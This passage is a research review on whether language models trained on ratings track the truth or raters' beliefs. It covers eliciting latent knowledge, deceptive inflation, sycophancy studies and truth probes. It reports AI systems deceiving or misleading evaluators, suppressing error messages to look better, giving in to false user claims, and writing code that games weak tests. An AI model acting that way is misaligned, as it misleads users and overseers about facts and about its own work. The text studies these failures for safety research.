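To predict the rater's belief, the model has to estimate the actual temperature and add 5 degrees. The rewarded answer is always 5 degrees too high, but the model can work it out only if some internal state represents the actual temperature correctly. A researcher could test this by changing that state from 20 to 22 degrees. If the model uses the state to predict the rater's belief, its answer should move from 25 to 27.

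Mistaken raters don't always have this effect. A model can learn that raters call Sydney the capital without storing anything about Canberra, because the raters' belief doesn't depend on where the Australian parliament meets. In an intermediate case, a rater approves of any program that passes three tests, so the model needs to work out what a program does on those three inputs but not on a fourth. Training on approval therefore favours accurate states where the raters' beliefs depend on the facts, and only in the detail that those beliefs depend on.

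The model may also need the facts for other tasks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* argues that tracking the truth is useful in so many contexts that it is plausible for a model to have a state that does so, even if its training rewards something else. There is some evidence that such a state can survive when the outputs are wrong. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes models trained to make systematic errors, where a linear probe could still recover the correct answers from the activations.

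### The reporter problem

If a model's internal states are accurate but its outputs are misleading, one might try to train it to report what those states represent. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this is difficult. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor receives video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

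Some of those actions might let a thief take the diamond while a fake image over the camera keeps the video looking fine. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must somehow register the tampering, much as the model in the thermometer example must register the actual temperature.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple situations, where they are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. At least two reporters would do well in this training:

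- The direct translator converts the predictor's states into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

A comparison in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows where they differ. Adding an ordinary theft to it gives three cases:

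| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the image | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the first two rows correctly, and both reporters do equally well on them. In the last row, a person who sees only a convincing video would answer "yes", and including that label in training would favour the simulator. Training with or without that label corresponds to the two versions of the 1,000 claims, with and without the misjudged ones. The predictor's states are the same in both cases, so it is only the reporter's output that no longer tracks the diamond.

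Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on, and they don't argue that training would probably produce the simulator. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, and training isn't guaranteed to produce the translator when the simulator gets the same loss.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief raises a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames of video. The vault barely changes from one attempt to the next, so the direct translator keeps saying that the diamond is gone. The human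 simulator switches to saying that the diamond is there as soon as the screen goes up too fast to see.

The proposal works only if the predictor has similar states for similar situations. If the predictor stores its information in something like sentences, a small change to its state, such as adding the equivalent of "not", can make it represent a very different situation. The translator's answers would then be the ones that change abruptly. Researchers would therefore have to establish, for each predictor, that the structure of its states corresponds to the structure of the world.

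Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the problem into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it gives what the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward under every change in conditions. They proved two results about evaluators who reward whatever they think is true:

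- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent could learn to predict, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator, so none is honest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may still produce a simulator.

The indifference condition usually doesn't hold for gradient descent, which tends to favour some solutions over others with the same loss. It might favour the translator, or it might favour the simulator if people's reasoning is easier to imitate than the predictor's states are to translate. The theorem covers only feedback on behaviour, so it might not apply to a method that examined the agent's internal states.

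Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They acknowledge that it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that the agent's model lacks. Their definition of honesty also assumes that there is a fact about what the agent's states represent. If there were no fact about whether a state represented the capital of Australia or the city that people call the capital, there would also be no fact about whether an agent that reported it was honestly answering a question about the capital.

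*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality and telling it the evaluator's quality each time. Users would then ask the trained model for what an ideal evaluator would approve of. Cases where good and poor evaluators disagree would help separate the truth from what poor evaluators believe. But if no evaluator in training was ideal, the model could take "ideal" to mean the best evaluator it had encountered, including that evaluator's mistakes.

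### Raters who see only part of what happened

The vault is imaginary, but real raters also often see less than the system they are rating does. Someone who asks an assistant to install software, for example, may see only a short log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what training on ratings selects for in this situation.

They assume that a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and estimates how good the whole outcome was. When comparing two outcomes, the rater usually prefers the one with the higher estimate:

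probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (estimate for A − estimate for B)))

The number β is larger for more consistent raters. If raters see everything, enough comparisons reveal the true value of every outcome, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. If they see only part and training doesn't account for this, the learned reward reflects their estimates of those values instead. The policy that earns the most reward is then the one whose results look best to the raters.

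The estimate can be too high or too low. Overestimation is the amount by which it exceeds the true value, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a trained policy with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy causes more overestimation on average, and its results look better.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy causes less underestimation on average, but its results are worse.

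For example, suppose an attempt to install a package succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 and failure −4, so an ordinary attempt is worth 1 on average. The assistant can also suppress error messages. This makes later faults harder to find, which lowers the value by 1 whether or not the installation succeeds, so the average falls to 0.

When the installation works, the user can't tell that the assistant suppressed errors, and values the result at 6. When it fails, nothing about the package appears in the log. Suppose the user then thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance of a hidden failure, which is worth −5, for an estimate of −0.5. On average, hiding errors looks worth (6 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or 2.75, so training will favour it over the honest attempt. That would change only if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 80%.

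Overjustification happens when the user is too suspicious. Suppose another package always installs correctly, which is worth 6, but the normal log doesn't show whether the installation succeeded. A user who thinks there is only a 40% chance that the assistant installed it values the result at 2.4. A detailed log would prove the success but annoy the user, reducing the value to 4. Training favours the detailed log because the user rates it at 4 rather than 2.4, even though the result with the normal log is actually worth 6.

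| Action | True average value | Rater's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Install the first package openly | 1 | 1 |
| Install it and hide errors | 0 | 2.75 |
| Install the second package with the normal log | 6 | 2.4 |
| Install it with a long log | 4 | 4 |

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest discussing what to do next. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would leave the adviser better informed but the student worse off.

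Their theorem is that at least one of the two failures must occur if what raters see depends only on what happened, with no randomness, and if the policy with the best ratings differs from the best policy in the following sense: neither is optimal by the other's standard. The reason is short. For any policy:

average estimate = true average value + average overestimation − average underestimation

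The trained policy has the higher average estimate but the lower true value, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation with a higher estimate is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower true value is called overjustification.

The result also applies to direct preference optimisation, the method in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example. They stipulate that the judges rank answers by truthfulness. If the judges can see only part of what an answer describes, the same procedure selects for answers that seem truthful to them.

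The theorem concerns behaviour and its effect on raters, and implies little about internal states. An assistant could suppress errors in every command before it had any information on whether the installation would fail. Its behaviour would count as deceptive inflation even if none of its internal states represented the failure or the user's beliefs. Lang and colleagues use a definition of deception that requires false beliefs produced in pursuit of something other than the truth, and their mathematics doesn't require an intention to deceive.

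Even if we know exactly how raters form their beliefs, their ratings may not be enough to determine what they want. For example, a successful installation looks the same to a rater whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the ratings depend only on an average of what the two outcomes are worth, and many different pairs of values would produce the same ratings. In four small simulated cases, a method that took the rater's limited view into account found the best policy three times, while ordinary training on ratings never did. Where the ambiguity remains, we can't tell from the ratings which of the rater's possible preferences the model's states were selected to serve.

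### From the reward to what a policy seeks

Ratings can also reflect raters' beliefs about how to get what they want. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. A system that learns a reward from her choices can easily treat eating vegetables as valuable in itself.

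Even a small confusion of this kind can do harm. Suppose a research assistant works in cycles of 100 steps. It spends 98 steps waiting for a question, one gathering sources, for a reward of −1, and one answering, for a reward of 100. Its true average reward is 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose raters like to see it gather sources because that usually leads to a good answer, and the learned reward for gathering becomes 5. Under the learned reward, a full cycle averages 105 ÷ 100, or 1.05 per step, while gathering sources forever averages 5 per step. An agent that maximised the learned reward would never answer, and its true reward would be −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple environment with the same structure.

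The phrase "an agent that maximised the learned reward" hides an assumption. Turner attacked it in the 2022 blog post *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward shapes a policy without thereby becoming what the policy seeks. In the simplest version of the kind of training that the post discusses, each update follows this rule:

change in weight = step size × reward × gradient of the log probability of the chosen action

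The reward sets how strongly the update reinforces the action. It isn't an input to the network, and the network doesn't need a state that represents it. Turner imagines training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The updates strengthen the processes that led the robot to do this, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. They strengthen a tendency to seek button presses only if that tendency was already influencing the robot's behaviour.

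Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly want other things.

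A model doesn't necessarily seek approval just because its reward followed approval, and its states don't have to be about approval either. Evolution kept the frog's visual state because it helped frogs have offspring, but the state doesn't represent offspring under any of the main theories of representation. Approval plays the same part in post-training as offspring do in evolution. To win approval, the model may have needed a state that tracks the capital of Australia or one that tracks what raters believe the capital is, and the reward's dependence on approval doesn't settle which.

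The objection doesn't change the outcome for the 200 misjudged claims. False answers are rewarded there, so training strengthens them whether or not the model seeks approval. The objection also doesn't refute the human-belief reply, which is about what states track. A state that tracks raters' beliefs could determine the answer directly, even in a model with no goal.

Several commenters on Turner's post doubt that policies will remain indifferent to reward. Christiano argues that once a system has a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will tend to select for it over time. Lukas Finnveden adds that an AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which action people will rate most highly. Steve Byrnes replies that training may not select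 a policy with a small advantage in reward, since other features of training, such as a bias towards simpler solutions, can favour a different one.

In the example of the 1,000 claims, a model that tracks the truth and memorises 200 exceptions gets as much reward as one that predicts raters, so those claims alone don't force a model to represent raters. But if training keeps adding claims on which raters make new but predictable mistakes, the memorised list will fail on each new one at first, while a model that predicts raters will often match their ratings. The advantage of predicting raters therefore grows with the variety of their predictable errors. This more clearly favours a state that tracks what raters believe than a goal of pleasing them.

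Turner limits the argument to certain training methods and acknowledges that he has not analysed what changes when the network is a pre-trained language model. That gap matters because such a model has learned from text in which people discuss ratings, tests and rewards, so it may already have states that represent them, which later training could strengthen. Researchers can test whether a model acts on such states by changing what it believes its grader rewards, keeping the task the same, and seeing whether its behaviour follows the change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using models from several stages of training.

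## What models trained on ratings and automatic checks track

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge a model's work from before and after its training on a proxy reward, then compared their judgements with the right answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training on ratings.

### Approval without correctness

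In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and the evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

For the story questions, the reward came from a reward model, which is a model of people's ratings. Wen and colleagues tried one trained on ratings of arguments about such stories and one trained on chatbot users' general preferences. For programs, the reward depended on two simple tests.

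| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of such arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so they show that the model's wrong outputs had become more convincing. When the researchers rewarded the model for being right, as a control, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Taken at face value, the experiment shows that rewarding approval selected for what raters believe, while rewarding correctness selected for the truth.

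The story task had a serious flaw, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the story, it couldn't determine which answer was right. The model being trained received only the start of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. In their reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time.

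They then repeated the version with general preferences, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or the version with the other reward model. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't read everything either.

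A reward that can't depend on the story can't select for states that track the story. The original result therefore shows what training favours when the truth doesn't affect the reward. In the corrected experiment, training favoured truth. Neither result covers the more worrying case, in which the model has information its raters lack. Chandna and colleagues also tested the newer model with the shortened stories, and accuracy stayed close to guessing, but this withheld the full story from both the reward model and the model in training. The deciding control would give the full story to the model in training and withhold it only from the reward model.

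### Statements made with indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues studied a similar case in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. The model played a shopping assistant that knew more about the products than the customer, who could see only prices. In each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, told that it lacked the feature, or told neither.

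| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present, before training | Claimed the feature was present, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The result fits the theorem about raters with a partial view, since customers couldn't check the claims that pleased them. But the trained model still claimed an absent feature 30 percentage points less often than a present one, so it must have kept some information about which features were present.

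Liang and colleagues also measured how closely the model's claims followed its beliefs. To estimate a belief, they asked the model a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it gave to the answer. Their Bullshit Index is

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a feature being present in each of half the products, and a 10% probability for each of the others. If its output attributes the feature only to the first half, the correlation between the probabilities and the attributions is 1 and the index is 0. If its output also attributes the feature to 80% of the second half, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, although the probabilities haven't changed. In the experiment, training raised the index by 0.285.

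These numbers favour the view that the model's outputs serve to win approval, while its underlying belief stays largely intact. However, the estimate of belief is another output, in a different format, and doesn't identify any internal state. The index also can't distinguish indifference from a one-sided preference for good news. In the example, the model says a product lacks the feature only when it believes so, and an indifferent speaker would not behave that way. A useful control would train a copy of the model on ratings from customers who had already received the product and checked the feature. If false claims stayed rare, the first customers' inability to check the feature would explain the original result.

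Training also nearly doubled the estimated harm to customers from each case of paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. For example, a model might praise an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A test of whether each of the model's sentences is true would not detect this harm.

### How ratings can increase agreement

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's view despite evidence against it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward increases it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

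new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Training increases agreement with a user's false belief exactly when the average of exp(β × reward) is higher for responses that agree than for responses that correct the user. Here β measures how strongly training optimizes for reward.

This can happen even if corrections earn more on average. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time. Every correction earns a reward of 1. A tenth of the agreeing responses are unusually charming and earn 4, while the rest earn 0, so agreeing earns 0.4 on average. With β at 0.1, agreement falls slightly, to 19.2%. With β at 1, it rises to 36.9%, because strong training concentrates probability on the few responses with the highest rewards.

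The effect almost disappears if the model almost never agreed with the false belief before training, since there is little agreement to amplify. It reverses if raters reliably reward corrections. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise attributes the direction of the change to bias in the comparisons, not to a uniform effect of training on ratings. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common.

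### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested how long commercial models hold on to a correct answer. Another AI model played a user who was sure of a falsehood and argued for it for up to 25 turns, adapting each argument to the tested model's last reply. The researchers used 100 questions that assumed a factual falsehood and 100 that assumed a stereotype. They counted a model as giving in only if it stated the falsehood or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice.

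| Model | Gave in on facts within 5 turns | Gave in on facts within 25 turns | Gave in on stereotypes within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

For each model, the figures for facts include between two and eight questions that the model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own. A human who checked 100 of the judgements agreed with 88.

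Three of these models show written reasoning before they reply, so the researchers could check whether the reasoning still contained the correct fact when the reply agreed with the user's false claim. For factual questions, it did in 76 of 92 cases for DeepSeek, 79 of 95 for Gemini and 26 of 52 for Claude. In one case, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply omitted it.

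Written reasoning is also output, and it may not reflect the computation that produced the reply. Still, a model can hardly write down a fact that it has no information about. The result therefore suggests that these replies follow the user's belief rather than the truth, and counts against the idea that the models had forgotten the facts. It doesn't show that ratings were responsible, because models could also have learned to give in from pre-training text, where people give in to persistent opponents. Repeating the conversations with copies of a model from each stage of training would help separate these explanations. A second control would add an equally stubborn user who is right, in line with *EvalSafetyGap*'s advice to vary the user's position and measure agreement and correctness separately. A model that gave in equally often to both users would be tracking the user's belief, whereas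 one that gave in mainly to the user who was right would still be tracking the facts.

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) compared training stages on personal decisions with no right answer, such as what to name a cat. Stating a preference first ("I've settled on Luna") raised agreement by an average of 24 points across 106 models. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, this effect grew from 19 to 42 points during direct preference optimisation. This is better evidence that training on preferences increases agreement, but it can't distinguish tracking belief from tracking truth, because no answer was true or false.

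Parikh also found that many newer models agree less when the user ends a suggestion with "right?" but more when the user states the same preference without it. Compared with a neutral question, GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, agreed 28 points less often in the first case and 48 points more often in the second. Developers may have trained these models against a familiar form of the request, and a test that uses only that form would make them look less sycophantic than they are.

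Measurements from more ordinary use give lower figures. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested gave more considerations for a user's initial leaning than against it, with no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Neither measurement shows whether a model has stopped tracking a fact, since a model can support a user while still representing that the user is wrong.

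### Probes for truth before and after post-training

Even when a model's answers are false, its internal states may still represent the truth. If a linear probe trained on those states can separate true statements from false ones, researchers call the direction it finds a truth direction.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared these directions in versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from before and after post-training. The directions were very similar, and adjusting activations along the earlier version's direction also worked in the later version. The researchers also tested whether the models used the information in their activations. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation with the corresponding one from "The city of Paris is in France". If the model's verdict moved from "false"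 towards "true", that activation had helped to determine it.

The places where this worked were almost the same before and after post-training. Activations from the model before post-training nearly always worked in the model after it, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the old states and added new ones. This is good evidence that post-training preserved the representation, at least for plain, undisputed statements when no user is pressing for a particular answer.

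Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on a model under pressure from a user. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after describing a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They counted a switch to the user's wrong answer as a sycophantic lie. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen honest answer above a randomly chosen dishonest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

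Probes trained on one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, worked well on others, such as logic, ethics and events in fiction. They almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55 in the main experiment. In a comparison of training stages, such probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in two Llama models before post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards. Post-training apparently moved the states for sycophantic answers away from those for other falsehoods.

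This could mean that truth is missing from those states or that they carry it in a different form. Ying and colleagues favour the second explanation, because a probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. But such a probe might combine unrelated signals. Suppose one unit is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but 0 whenever a user has stated an opinion. A second unit has the same values for true and false statements when a user has stated an opinion, and is 0 otherwise. The sum of the two units then separates true statements from false ones in every case, although each unit does so only in some.

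In their interventions, pushing activations along a direction specific to one subject increased the model's confidence in correct answers, but pushing them along the general direction slightly worsened performance. The network may therefore make little use of the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

A probe can also fail in a new setting because the model represents the same information along a different direction, so the failure doesn't show that the information is lost. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that adding an instruction to judge correctness changed the truth directions. For simple factual questions, the old and new directions were almost perpendicular in some layers.

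### Truth or something that coincides with it

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that a successful probe may detect something that merely coincides with truth in its training examples. For instance, the city and country named in a true statement often appear together in text, so a probe could succeed by detecting this association. Negated statements separate truth from the association, because adding "not" reverses a statement's truth but leaves the names the same.

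| Statement | True | Names often occur together | The misinformed raters believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | No |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | Yes | Yes |

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applied this test to eight models, training probes on affirmative statements and testing them on negated ones. The truth directions were more consistent in the more capable models. As a further control, probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes hadn't created the distinction.

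These results make word association a less likely explanation in capable models, but they don't show whether a state tracks truth or what most people believe. The two agree in the first four rows of the table and differ only in the last, and the usual test statements are simple ones that nobody disputes. A state that tracks what most people believe would pass every test on negations and new subjects.

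One of Ying and colleagues' experiments comes closer to separating truth from what a particular user wants. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements went against the request. They then trained a probe with true statements labelled as dishonest, and it scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score so far below 0.5 means that the probe mostly ranked the statements the wrong way round, though Ying and colleagues treat it as a failure to generalise. We would expect this reversal if the model's states still partly tracked truth, because the labels were reversed. The result is therefore evidence that the states track truth rather than the user's expectations, but it doesn't distinguish truth from common belief.

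To find out whether a model's state represents truth or raters' beliefs, a researcher could train a probe on undisputed statements and test it on claims that most raters get wrong, before and after the model is trained on their ratings. If the state followed the truth both times, the model would have kept its representation of truth. If it followed the truth before and the raters' beliefs afterwards, training would have changed what the state represents. If it already followed common belief before the model was trained on ratings, they would not be the cause.

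The evidence already favours the view that models still represent familiar facts when their output fails to reflect them. Du and colleagues found these representations still in place after post-training, and the reasoning of models that gave in to a user usually contained the right answer. The main evidence against this view is weak. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe on their trained models, and it did little better than guessing. But they had built it from just two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked if it is a helpful AI, so we can infer little from its failure about what other probes would find.

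If a reply "fails to follow" the state that registers the truth, it might be independent of that state, or the model might be using the state to work out what will please the user, as the model with the accurate temperature sensor did. A researcher could test which is happening by changing the state while a model is giving in to the user. If the reply stayed the same, the model would be ignoring the state, and if the reply changed in a fitting way, the model would be using an accurate state to produce a false answer.

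### Rewards from automatic checks

A rater's approval depends on what the rater believes. Automatic checks instead test what a program does when it runs, or compare a mathematical answer with a known solution. A misconception that all raters share doesn't affect the result of these checks unless whoever wrote the check shared it too. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat a bias in a reward based on such checks as a fault in how developers specified the check, not as a reflection of what people prefer.

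A check usually covers only part of the task. A program that fails on 20% of possible inputs will pass two randomly chosen tests 64% of the time, but 34 such tests only about 0.05% of the time. Wen and colleagues used programming problems with 34 tests each on average, but their main reward required a program to pass only the two easiest. They chose this reward to imitate their evaluators, who had written 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

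An automatic check also makes the same mistakes every time, unlike a rater who makes random ones, so training can exploit any gap in a fixed set of tests.

After the model was trained on the two easiest tests, some of its wrong programs passed all the tests that an evaluator wrote, usually three to five. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but all of the evaluator's. The earlier version's program, also wrong, passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test. The evaluators' tests weren't used in training, so the model hadn't memorised them. It seems to have learned to write programs that work on simple inputs.

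This suggests that the model tracked passing the check rather than doing the task. In a control that distinguishes the two, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing the full set of tests. Correctness rose, and the evaluators' confidence matched it better. However, Chandna and colleagues found that the study's setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read. They didn't retrain the model without these limits.

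Checking only a final answer also ignores the argument for it. In the control for the story questions, a right answer earned the same reward whether the argument for it was good or bad. The model chose correctly more often, but its arguments were generally unconvincing and led many evaluators to say they were unsure. Anyone who relies on such a model's explanations therefore can't assume that they improved along with its answers.

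Suppose the trained programming model has an internal state that is active when a draft program will pass the simple tests. Whether the program will pass them doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so the state can be right or wrong about it. But if the state is active for a program that passes those tests and fails the rest, it is correct if it represents "passes simple tests" and mistaken if it represents "works". The same ambiguity arose with the coin and the end of the level. On Shea's approach, what the state represents depends on what earned the reward, which favours "passes simple tests" for the main experiment and "works", or something very close to it, for the control.

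A researcher could test what drives the model's behaviour by giving it a programming task whose tests contradict the written instructions. If the model wrote a program that passed the tests, that would be some evidence that passing the check drives its behaviour, but the model might instead take the tests to be a better guide to what the user wants. Changing only what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model followed the instructions only when it expected the grader to check them, its choice would depend on passing the check and not on doing what the user asked.
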